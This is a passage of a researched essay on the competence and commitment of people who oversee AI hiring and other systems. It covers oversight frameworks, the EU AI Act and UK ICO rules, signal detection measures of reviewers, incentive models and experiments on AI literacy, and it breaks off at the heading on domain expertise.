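# The competence and commitment of people who oversee AI systems

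## Who oversees AI systems and what the role requires

Human oversight of an AI system is supervision by people with the authority to influence how it runs or what its outputs lead to. An overseer is anyone, from a caseworker to a board member, whom an organisation has authorised to review, override or stop the system. Legislators and company managements rely on overseers to notice the system's errors and act on them, mainly where an error can do serious damage, as in medicine or recruitment. Overseers will do this only if they understand the system well enough to judge it and are willing to use their authority.

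*Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of a recruitment report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes an employer whose software questions job applicants, analyses their answers and marks each applicant red, amber or green. The hiring manager sees the colours and can open the answers. The manager has been trained to review every score, but in practice looks first at the green applicants, reviews perhaps some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as decisions by the software alone, even though a person clicked on each of them. It contrasts this with a case in which a recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, weighs them against other material such as CVs, and then decides on each applicant.

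Both employers can point to a named person who approved every outcome. Oversight is substantive when the overseer examines the case or the system and would intervene if it were wrong, and nominal when the review exists on paper or as a click but would not catch or correct an error. One person can do both. The manager studies the green applicants but accepts the red scores without checking them, so the people whom a wrong score would hurt most get only nominal oversight. The employer's records don't settle which kind of oversight took place. The override rate, the share of AI outputs that overseers change or reject, will be equally low for a careless recruiter and for a careful one who works with an accurate tool.

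### Kinds of overseer

A hiring manager who uses AI software to review applicants one at a time is the most familiar kind of overseer, but other people also oversee that software. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers of oversight. Real-time overseers monitor individual outputs and can correct them before they do harm. Systemic overseers follow the system's behaviour over many cases and can have it recalibrated, redesigned or retrained. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties.

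The framework includes a worked example from hiring. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. One program transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, gives each person a fit score between 0 and 100 per cent. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially when the speaker's first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score.

Gaube and colleagues give boards and executives no layer of their own, but people with comparable powers appear in their example from radiology: a governance committee limits an AI tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends it for the conditions where it has failed. In a company, the board, its committees and the executives hold this kind of power over whole systems. Applied to the hiring case, the division of labour looks like this:

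| Overseer | Who, in the hiring case | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | One applicant's video and score, with warnings about bad sound and transcription errors | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Systemic | Technician | Benchmarks and fairness measures across many applicants | Warn the other overseers; stop the scoring software |
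| Compliance | Compliance officer | Problems that the manager or the technician reports | Decide whether they amount to unfair treatment; stop the software; propose remedies |
| Senior | Board member or executive | Mostly what staff report upwards | Restrict or withdraw the system; set budgets, deadlines and staffing for everyone below |

These people need different knowledge. A manager who notices one garbled transcript can't tell from it that non-native speakers as a group score lower. The technician can see that pattern in the aggregate results but can't help an applicant the manager has already rejected. A director may never look at an output and has to judge whether the staff's account of the system is good enough to act on. When the researchers filled in their own template for this case, they also found a risk in dividing the work, because each of the two formally designated overseers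 might leave a problem to the other.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive from this what an overseer needs. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A person can have any three of these and lack the fourth.

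Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Suppose a recruiter sees that the software has garbled an applicant's answers and overrides the score, but headquarters disregards overrides by default, so the applicant is still rejected. Sterz and colleagues call such choices pseudo-options, as they do a stop button that does not work, and distinguish them from options that are real but unattractive. By that distinction, a recruiter whose override would annoy a superior still has causal power, and any reluctance to use it falls under fitting intentions.

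Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. The knowledge need not be perfect, but it may have to include social or legal norms, since nobody can spot discrimination without some idea of what counts as discrimination. A recruiter without epistemic access may be conscientious and have full authority but not know that bad sound lowers scores, and so take a low score as a sign of a weak applicant and confirm it in good faith.

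Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep removes it, and so does work so monotonous that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles. A recruiter who has spent hours reviewing near-identical recordings may know about the sound problem, want to catch it, and still fail to take in the warning on the screen.

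A person has fitting intentions if they mean to reduce risk while giving due weight to other interests, such as those of the system's users. A recruiter who lacks only fitting intentions knows that the score is unreliable, is alert and could override it with a click, but approves it anyway because reopening the file would delay the shortlist. Frequent intervention doesn't prove that oversight is good, because bad intentions can also lead someone to intervene. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and deliberately overturns the system's output whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

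Conflicting duties are a more ordinary cause of trouble. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite additional people who look less suitable on paper. The hiring manager described by Gaube and colleagues also has conflicting duties. The manager uses the scores to choose whom to invite and answers to a group leader for finishing quickly, while also overseeing those scores in real time. Combining these roles saves money, but it gives responsibility for slowing a decision to the person who gains most from making it quickly.

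Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of the four conditions because a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, which the conditions on knowledge, self-control and power already cover. They add that an overseer without competence will probably not be effective at all. An overseer needs AI literacy to gain epistemic access to an AI system. AI literacy is the knowledge and skill to judge what the system can do, how it fails and what its output means. Commitment is an overseer's willingness to put effort into review and to intervene when doing so is unwelcome or against their interests. The nearest concept in the literature is fitting intentions, which is broader because it also rules out malice.

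According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. They equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The recruiter who did not know about the sound problem, and could not have known, is therefore neither responsible nor effective. The recruiter who knew about it and approved the score anyway is fully responsible but still not effective. Blaming a named overseer may satisfy an organisation's need for accountability, but it helps the applicant only if the prospect of blame changes what the overseer does.

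How much of each condition is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and set no threshold. The lack of a threshold matters less for causal power, because an employer can test it by pressing the stop button in a drill or checking that an override reaches the applicant's file. An employer can also learn a good deal about self-control from working hours and caseloads. Epistemic access and fitting intentions are much harder to establish from outside because they are states of mind. A recruiter's click to approve a ranking looks the same whether the recruiter understood the score, misread it or did not care.

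The conditions for effective oversight are also hard to separate. Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight and mark which conditions each one affects. Training, motivation, conscientiousness and good job design appear under both knowledge and intentions. Exhaustion damages both, as does automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When a system has worked well for a long time, its overseer has good reason to attend to other things, but may keep doing so after that reason is gone. Accountability can help or hinder oversight. Having to justify decisions may sharpen an overseer's attention, but an overseer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output pass to avoid writing one. The list rests on argument and selected psychological findings, and Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that parts of it still need considerable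 empirical research.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal description of the overseer's role. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed and put them on the market, and deployers, the organisations that use a system under their own authority. In the hiring case, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

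Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, a class that includes software for selecting job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under Article 14(4) the provider has to put the overseer in a position to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

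- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Sterz and colleagues map this list onto their own conditions. Understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access, the powers to override and to stop correspond to causal power and self-control, and awareness of automation bias relates to both epistemic access and self-control. They find the list uneven. It puts a specific item, a stop button, next to a very vague one, an understanding of limitations. It includes only one of many psychological biases. It also covers the interpretation of outputs but doesn't mention inputs. That omission is serious in the hiring case, where the fault enters with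 the sound recording and the final score looks normal.

Every item on the list concerns what the overseer is able to do. A provider can supply good documentation, clear warnings and a working override, and the recruiter can still ignore all of them. Article 26(2) addresses the overseers themselves. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it sets no standard beyond the word "necessary". Sterz and colleagues read the article as requiring that overseers have epistemic access and causal power.

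Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems for them. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published on 24 July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and in force since 27 July, weakened this duty. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new wording, shows that providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy"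 but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

The European Union gave its reasons for the change in the preamble. Stakeholders had reported that a strict duty did not suit every type of provider and deployer, and data indicated that it burdened smaller firms especially. The preamble also calls AI literacy a strategic priority regardless of legal duties and sanctions. In place of a required level of literacy, the European Commission is to publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises on the Act, is to recommend common objectives. The duty remains mandatory, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out. However, it is no longer tied to a result. To meet the old duty, an employer had to form some view of whether its staff knew enough. The new duty requires employers to act,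 and a course can count even if a particular recruiter learns nothing from it.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but a new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit the application of several requirements, including Article 14, for some high-risk AI. The Commission may do this for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I, where the product's own safety law protects people at least equally well. It may not limit Article 26 under this provision.

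The larger change is to the timetable. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), written after the negotiators had settled the text, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an information page published after the law took effect, gives delays of 16 and 12 months, which lead to the same dates when counted from the original deadlines of 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The European Union attributed the postponement partly to the late arrival of the technical standards that providers are to use to show compliance. Until December 2027, then, the AI Act obliges an employer to support its recruiters' AI literacy, but not yet to put competent people with real authority in charge of a hiring system.

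### British guidance on meaningful human involvement

British law places no general duty on the same recruiter to oversee high-risk AI. Instead, data protection rules attach special safeguards to significant decisions that a machine takes alone. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 22A to the UK's General Data Protection Regulation, under which a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* confirms that the provision is now in force.

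The ICO considers involvement meaningful if a person can have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and has the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter it. Someone who applies the machine's result without properly considering whether it was appropriate does not meet this test. The ICO applies the test to each decision separately, so careful attention to the applicants at the top of a ranking does not count as meaningful involvement in decisions about those at the bottom. Configuring the scoring model does not count either, because experts and managers did that long before any particular applicant applied. More detailed guidance is in draft, and Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* gives 29 May 2026 as the end of the consultation. In the law firm Stevens & Bolton's summary of the draft, the reviewer is someone with real authority who understands the basis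 of the output and can challenge or override it.

An employer who falls short of this standard has a choice, which the AI Act will not offer for high-risk systems. It can involve a person meaningfully in the decision on every applicant, or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. Many employers seem to have done neither. The ICO's findings date from March 2026 and draw on contact with more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most of these employers believed their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence pointed to decisions by the tool alone. Managers were often unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants. The sample is not representative, but the result fits a survey the ICO cites, in which a background-checking company asked 1,000 people in human resources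 and recruitment and found that 37 per cent automated rejections entirely.

### Willingness in the legal texts

The European and British texts both name competence and authority as things an overseer needs, but neither mentions willingness. Sterz and colleagues found that fitting intentions have "little direct equivalent" in the AI Act, which regulates people's actions rather than their motives. They add that the Act's penalties give a strong incentive to comply. However, those penalties fall on providers, deployers and other operators. They give an employer a reason to care about oversight, but whether a recruiter overseeing a hiring system also cares depends on targets, workload and how the last person who delayed a shortlist was treated.

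The lawmakers' restraint is understandable, since a regulator cannot inspect an intention. The British test comes closest to doing so, because it depends on whether the person actually considered the decision, which takes effort. Stakeholders told the ICO that ensuring and demonstrating more than token involvement was a key challenge, and the ICO responded with draft guidance and use cases for employers. Its recruitment chapter gives clear examples of involvement that is and isn't token, but no measure for the cases in between. Among researchers, Gaube and colleagues go a little further by counting willingness among the preconditions for intervention and including an entry for overseers' intentions in their template. Their completed hiring case records the overseers' abilities and responsibilities but nothing about their intentions. The template permits such omissions, but this one is notable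 because the hiring manager's two roles conflict.

The laws mention competence, unlike commitment, but the AI Act does not specify how many of a system's errors a competent overseer should catch or how a deployer could find out. Since July 2026, the literacy duty has expressly required no particular level from anyone. The ICO's hiring manager had received the training, could open every applicant's answers and had the authority to depart from the colours, yet nobody had read the red applications. An inspector who checked the file for training and authority would still find both in order.

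## How lack of knowledge can be told apart from lack of will

An inspector who finds that a hiring manager has adequate training and authority could also count how many of the software's errors the manager corrected. If the manager missed most of them, the employer would still need to find out why. A manager who doesn't know that bad sound lowers scores needs to be taught this, but one who knows it and still doesn't open the files will gain little from a course and may need a lighter caseload or a reason to make the effort.

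Signal detection theory may help tell managers who lack knowledge from those who lack will. It measures separately how well a person distinguishes bad cases from good ones and how readily that person acts. These are imperfect measures of AI literacy and commitment, respectively.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory deals with decisions on noisy evidence, such as whether a medical test indicates disease or a defendant is guilty (Wixted, 2026, *Signal Detection Theory*). Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. The overseer has to detect errors, and Langer and colleagues count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors. Sensitivity is how well the overseer detects errors. Response bias is the overseer's tendency to report an error, given the evidence they perceive. Researchers commonly express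 response bias as the criterion, which is the amount of evidence an overseer requires before intervening.

Suppose a reviewer either approves or overrides each output. Overriding a wrong output is a hit, approving it is a miss, and overriding a sound output is a false alarm. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides. The false-alarm rate F is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer overrides. The standard formulas for sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are:

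d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, or bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half of the area under the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.5) is 0. Eighty per cent lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so z(0.8) is 0.84. Similarly, z(0.1) is −1.28. Any spreadsheet can do the conversion.

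The formulas assume that every output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some sound ones look worse than some wrong ones. In the simplest version of the theory, these impressions form two normal curves of equal width, one for sound outputs and one for wrong ones, and d′ is the distance between their means in standard deviations. The reviewer overrides any output more suspicious than a certain cut-off, and c is the distance of that cut-off from the midpoint between the curves. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 overrides wrong and sound outputs at the same rate, while one with a high positive c lets doubtful outputs pass. The meaning of c's sign depends on what the reviewer is trying to detect. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a preprint on combining human and machine judgements, treats correct advice as the thing to detect, so there a positive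 c means a tendency to reject.

### Three reviewers and one override rate

An invented example shows what the formulas add to a simple count of overrides. A hiring system produces 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewer A overrides 40 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so H is 0.8 and F is 0.1. Then d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c = −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. Reviewer B tells wrong recommendations from sound ones as well as A does but demands far more evidence before overriding. Reviewer C can barely tell them apart and also seldom overrides.

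| Reviewer | d′ | c | Errors caught, of 50 | Sound outputs overridden, of 950 | Total overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.12 | 0.22 | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| B | 2.12 | 1.5 | about 17 | about 5 | about 22 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.81 | about 3 | about 19 | about 22 |

B and C each override about 2.2 per cent of the outputs, but about three in four of B's overrides are right, compared with about one in seven of C's. An employer who looks only at the override rate can't see this difference.

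Counting correct final decisions misleads in a different way. B ends up with the right result in about 96 per cent of cases, C in 93 per cent and A in 89.5 per cent. Somebody who approved everything unread would score 95 per cent, because 95 per cent of the outputs were sound. By this count A, who catches the most errors, is the worst of the four. Wixted warns against using percentage correct because it mixes a person's ability to discriminate with their response bias. He also warns against testing people on only one kind of item. A reviewer who sees only wrong outputs can score full marks by overriding everything.

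To calculate H and F, an employer has to know which outputs were wrong. In hiring this is often impossible, because nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Langer and colleagues say that anyone who measures the detection of unfairness must also first choose a standard of fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, ask whether an overseer at the deployer is bound by the provider's interpretation of fairness. They conclude that the "unbiased true outcome" is unstable for an important part of overseers' work, which makes it hard to establish that a machine has unduly influenced a decision. They think expert testimony may be the only workable proof for now.

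The formulas also fail for the people an employer most wants to identify. A reviewer who approves everything has an H and an F of 0, and z(0) does not exist. The usual correction replaces a count of zero with half a case. With 50 wrong and 950 sound outputs, a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would then get a d′ of about 0.95, nearly twice C's. That score comes entirely from the unequal numbers of wrong and sound outputs. Wixted advises treating a large number of such extreme rates as a sign of a faulty test and repairing the test, for instance by using more cases, before resorting to a correction.

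### When checking pays

Signal detection theory describes what a reviewer does with evidence. It doesn't explain why a reviewer would open the file and look for evidence in the first place. A second invented example, a deliberately crude model of effort, supplies a reason. A self-interested reviewer checks a case only if

error rate × chance of catching the error × value of a catch to the reviewer > cost of checking.

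Suppose a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors in the outputs they check. Each catch is worth 50 units to the reviewer, in praise, pay or peace of mind, and each check takes time and trouble equivalent to 1.5 units. If 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, the average benefit of a check is 0.05 × 0.8 × 50 = 2.0 units, which is more than the 1.5 it takes. If the system improves until only 1 per cent are wrong, the benefit falls to 0.4 units and the reviewer stops checking. The break-even error rate is 3.75 per cent.

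A more accurate system can therefore weaken review and, in this example, leave applicants worse off. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the reviewer checks everything, and 10 of the 50 errors in every 1,000 outputs get through. At 3 per cent, the reviewer checks nothing, and all 30 errors get through. The number of uncorrected errors doesn't return to 10 until the error rate falls to 1 per cent. To keep the reviewer checking at 1 per cent, the value of a catch would have to rise from 50 to more than 187.5.

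Economists have studied for some years how working with AI can reduce people's effort. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, an article about a model by Susan Athey and colleagues, warned that human resource managers might put less effort into finding good candidates if AI systems had too much authority. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua formally models people who work less hard as their AI becomes more accurate, so a firm has to weigh the AI's quality against the lost effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the result the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they find a firm may rationally prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

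The most general proof is in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026). It considers workers who correct an AI's output and whose effort the employer cannot see. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. For more elaborate pay rules, the paper proves a weaker lower bound that also grows without limit as p approaches zero. Random spot checks of ordinary cases don't solve the problem, because a worker who copies the AI will be right in almost all of them. Yin and colleagues avoid the problem by planting known errors and paying a bonus for each one caught, so the reward for effort depends on the number of planted errors instead of the AI's own error rate.

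All of this assumes that reviewers weigh effort against reward, but many people take care over their work for other reasons. The models show what behavior the incentives encourage, and there is some evidence that people respond to them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people reduced their effort when they saw a confident AI prediction.

Skipping a check doesn't necessarily show bad will, however. The reviewer in the crude model considers only what they personally gain and lose, whereas *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, models a worker who also counts the time other people lose when an error gets through. In its example, finding an error in a case that has one takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a missed error later takes up 600 minutes of people's time. Even this worker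 should stop checking once the error rate falls below 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85 per cent. Above that threshold, the right amount of checking rises gradually with the error rate, from less than one minute per case at 1 per cent to about nine minutes at 5 per cent. A reviewer who spends 50 seconds on a file could therefore be careless or could be checking it for the right amount of time.

Actual behaviour may be less gradual. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models checking that starts with obvious mistakes and takes more effort as it goes deeper, and finds abrupt switches in workers' behaviour. Where such switches occur, two reviewers with almost the same attitude can leave very different records because they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

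### Why d′ is not a score for literacy

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that d′ reflects knowledge. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with or without AI help. Participants who knew more about this kind of task had a higher d′, and their knowledge made no difference to c. But everyone in the experiment had the words on the screen and had to give an answer, whereas a reviewer at work can approve a case without opening it.

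A fourth invented reviewer, D, has exactly A's skill and standard of evidence but opens only 160 of the 1,000 files, chosen at random, and approves the rest unread. D catches about 6 errors and overrides about 15 sound outputs, for a total of about 22 overrides, the same as B and C. Calculated over all 1,000 cases, D's d′ is about 1.0, less than half of A's, and D's c is 1.64, even though D knows everything A knows and applies A's criterion to every file D opens.

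A low d′ can therefore mean that the reviewer doesn't understand the system or that the reviewer didn't look. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring AI as a signal detection task, note that deficits in attention, motivation or training can all make an overseer miss a warning sign. Logs of which files a reviewer opened would help in D's case, since the employer could calculate d′ for those files alone, but they would not help with a reviewer who opens every file without paying attention.

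Reviewers may also miss errors because they have too many files. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a preprint on governing AI output where mistakes have severe consequences, argues that even motivated supervisors have limited capacity. In its example, AI triples the number of applications that reach a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals still rise by half. The preprint adds that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so a more accurate system leaves behind errors that are harder to find. Either a heavy workload or the rarity of errors can therefore give a reviewer with knowledge and goodwill a poor d′ (the ability to tell bad files from good ones).

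### Why c is not a score for commitment

B looks like a reluctant overseer. B could catch 40 errors, as A does, and catches 17. Whether that is a failing depends on what mistakes cost. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best criterion follows from the frequency of the thing to be detected, the reviewer's sensitivity, and the costs and benefits of the possible outcomes. With normal curves of equal width, the best value is

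c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × K] / d′,

where ln is the natural logarithm, p is the error rate, and K is the cost of a needless override divided by the cost of a missed error. With p at 5 per cent, K at 1 and d′ at 2.12, the best c is 1.39. B's 1.5 is close to ideal if a needless override does as much harm as a missed error. A's 0.22 is ideal if a missed error is about 12 times as harmful. An employer who thinks a wrongful rejection very serious and an unnecessary second look cheap will want reviewers like A. The figure of 1.5 can't show whether B is timid, lazy or working to a different and perhaps defensible view of the costs.

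The best c also rises as errors become rarer. If only 1 per cent of outputs are wrong and K stays at 1, the best c is about 2.2, so a conscientious reviewer should become less ready to override the system as it improves. *Beyond AI advice* takes a different approach and reaches a similar conclusion, that leaning towards the AI's advice improves the joint result when the AI is more accurate than the person.

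Fear also changes c, the reviewer's threshold for overriding. If every override brings paperwork or annoys a superior, c rises. If the employer punishes only missed errors, c falls and the reviewer overrides more outputs that were sound. This reviewer may look brave but be acting out of self-protection. The motive will disappear with the punishment, though some would call this a kind of commitment because the reviewer does intervene.

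Screen layout can also affect the criterion, c. Benk and Miller randomly assigned participants to work without AI or with one of four kinds of AI help. Three of the four included an explicit recommendation from a system set to be right 70 per cent of the time. In those groups, c was between 0.19 and 0.34 lower than in the group without AI, which means that participants needed less evidence to accept that a theme was present. The fourth group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation, and its c did not differ significantly from that of the group without AI. Because participants were assigned at random, differences in commitment are unlikely to explain these results. The participants were looking for themes in word puzzles, not errors in AI output, so the experiment shows that an interface can shift the criterion but not how large the shift would be for overseers.

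A reviewer can also look unwilling because they hold a false belief about the error rate. The self-interested reviewer in the effort model stops checking when the rate is 1 per cent. If the true rate is 5 per cent but the reviewer believes it is 1 per cent, they will stop checking as well. Lijo produced this pattern in an AI model by having it check figures in short business briefs and telling it that errors were ten times less frequent than they were. Compared with when it knew the true rate, the model checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief, and the share of briefs in which it let a wrong figure through rose from zero to 22.5 per cent. The whole decline in accuracy came from reduced effort. Lijo cautions that an experiment on one AI model with costs written into its instructions is not direct evidence about people.

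Lack of will can also be mistaken for lack of knowledge. A formal model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that people may rely too much on AI even when they have perfect information, because thinking a case through takes more effort than accepting the recommendation. Such people would learn nothing new from a course on automation bias.

### Varying training and incentives separately

A single set of figures fits several explanations, so the employer has to change something and see what happens. Teaching helps reviewers who can't recognise an error, while a better reward for careful work helps those who can but don't try. An employer could therefore divide its reviewers at random into four groups, giving one a course on how the system fails, another a reward for accurate review, another both, and the last neither. All of them would then review the same mixture of sound and wrong outputs,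 with the same amount of time. This design is an inference from the models, and none of the papers discussed so far sets it out as a way of diagnosing overseers.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) suggest controlled experiments to compare oversight arrangements, which is close to a test that would separate lack of knowledge from lack of will. They point out that an overseer's understanding of a system and their automation bias are both hard to measure. An experiment that varies training and incentives avoids part of this difficulty because it requires only a record of reviewers' hits and false alarms, not a direct measure of what they know or want.

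If the invented reviewer D receives a reward that makes it worthwhile to open all 1,000 files, D's results should rise to A's level, with 40 errors caught and a d′ of 2.12. A course would do little for D. C reads every file but can't see what is wrong, so C needs the course. Neither measure should raise B's d′ much, because it is already high. If B's caution is a problem, the employer has to change what happens to people who override, or tell B the consequences of a missed error. If detection improves only in the group that received both the course and the reward, the reviewers probably lacked both knowledge and a reason to use it. If it improves in no group, the likely causes are too little time, a screen that doesn't show the relevant facts, or a weak course and a reward too small to matter. Varying the caseload in the same way would test for lack of time. Causal power, another condition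 set by Sterz and colleagues, has to be in place from the start, since nobody will bother with overrides that have no effect.

The employer should judge the outcome by d′ rather than by the number of errors caught. Suppose C gets a bonus for every error caught and starts overriding on slight suspicion, so that C's criterion falls from 1.81 to A's 0.22. C would then catch about 26 errors instead of 3, but would also override about 303 sound outputs, and C's d′ would still be 0.5. A reward for accurate review has to count needless overrides against the reviewer, because otherwise reviewers can earn more just by overriding more often.

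Training and incentives are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. A course on the system's failures normally mentions how often it fails, and a reviewer who learns that the error rate is 5 per cent and not 1 per cent has a new reason to check. The reviewer would then catch more errors after training by trying harder, even if they are no better at recognising one. Employers can reduce this problem by telling all four groups the error rate and using the course only to teach what errors look like. They could also make information about the error rate a separate treatment. Lijo proposes something similar for an experiment in which consultants with AI worked faster and made more mistakes than a control group, perhaps because they trusted the AI too much or saw little at stake. He argues that the published data cannot separate these explanations, but that an experiment which varied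 the stakes or told participants the error rate could.

Incentives can also lead people to learn. Someone offered a bonus may study the system's weaknesses at home, and over several months the bonus would appear to have the same effect as a course. A short trial limits this problem. The trial also needs a group that gets neither the course nor the bonus. In Benk and Miller's experiment, d′ rose between the practice round and the test in every group, including the one without AI, so a company that compared its reviewers before and after a course might credit the course with improvement that came from practice.

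An employer with only a handful of reviewers can't form four groups. It can switch a reward on and off for the same person in randomly chosen weeks, but it can't make anyone forget a course, so it should try the reward first and the training afterwards. Boards are even harder to test, because estimating rates of hits and false alarms takes dozens of comparable decisions with known answers. A director who votes once in five years on whether to halt a system provides only one decision, and often nobody will ever know whether it was right.

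## Experiments on whether knowledge and training help reviewers catch errors

Reviewers can have knowledge of the domain, of AI in general, and of a particular system's failures. A recruiter, for example, might know what makes a good applicant, that AI systems often sound sure when they are wrong, or that one program gives low scores to people with poor audio. Experiments bearing on these three kinds of knowledge have mostly involved doctors, students and online volunteers. Domain expertise usually reduces the number of errors reviewers miss, but they still miss many. General instruction about AI has had mixed results. Showing reviewers which outputs are likely to be wrong has helped most consistently.

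### Measuring AI literacy

Researchers often measure AI literacy by asking people to rate themselves. *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026), a study of graduate students who used AI in their coursework, relied on the Meta AI Literacy Scale, a questionnaire with nine dimensions and a total score. Its only objective test of what students could do without the AI was three knowledge questions about the material in one course.

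In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), one group of American adults played the part of a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, being trained. Afterwards they rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in the control group, a gap of nearly 0.6 standard deviations. They may have learned that much, or the exercise may only have made them feel better informed.

Feeling informed about AI is a poor guide to how well someone uses it. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) found no robust link between French pupils' questionnaire answers about AI and how well they handled a chatbot or solved the tasks. The questionnaire asked, for instance, whether pupils knew ChatGPT's limits. Nobody had validated it for their age group, so the lack of a link may partly reflect a weak questionnaire.

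People can also badly misjudge their own performance. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI on 20 logic problems from the American Law School Admission Test. On average, they overestimated their scores by four points. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people replicated the findings. The researchers promised extra money for accurate self-assessment, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, so participants had a reason to be careful.

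This correlation doesn't show that learning about AI causes overconfidence. When people rate their own AI literacy, those who think well of themselves will tend to score high on both literacy and confidence. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, offers another explanation in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*: AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. AI also doesn't always distort self-assessment. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and the groups that had used AI were no less accurate than the group that hadn't. Every group for which the paper gives figures slightly underestimated its score.

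An employer who asks reviewers how well they understand AI may therefore learn mainly how confident they are. To learn whether they can find errors, the employer has to test them on work that contains known errors.

### Expertise in the domain

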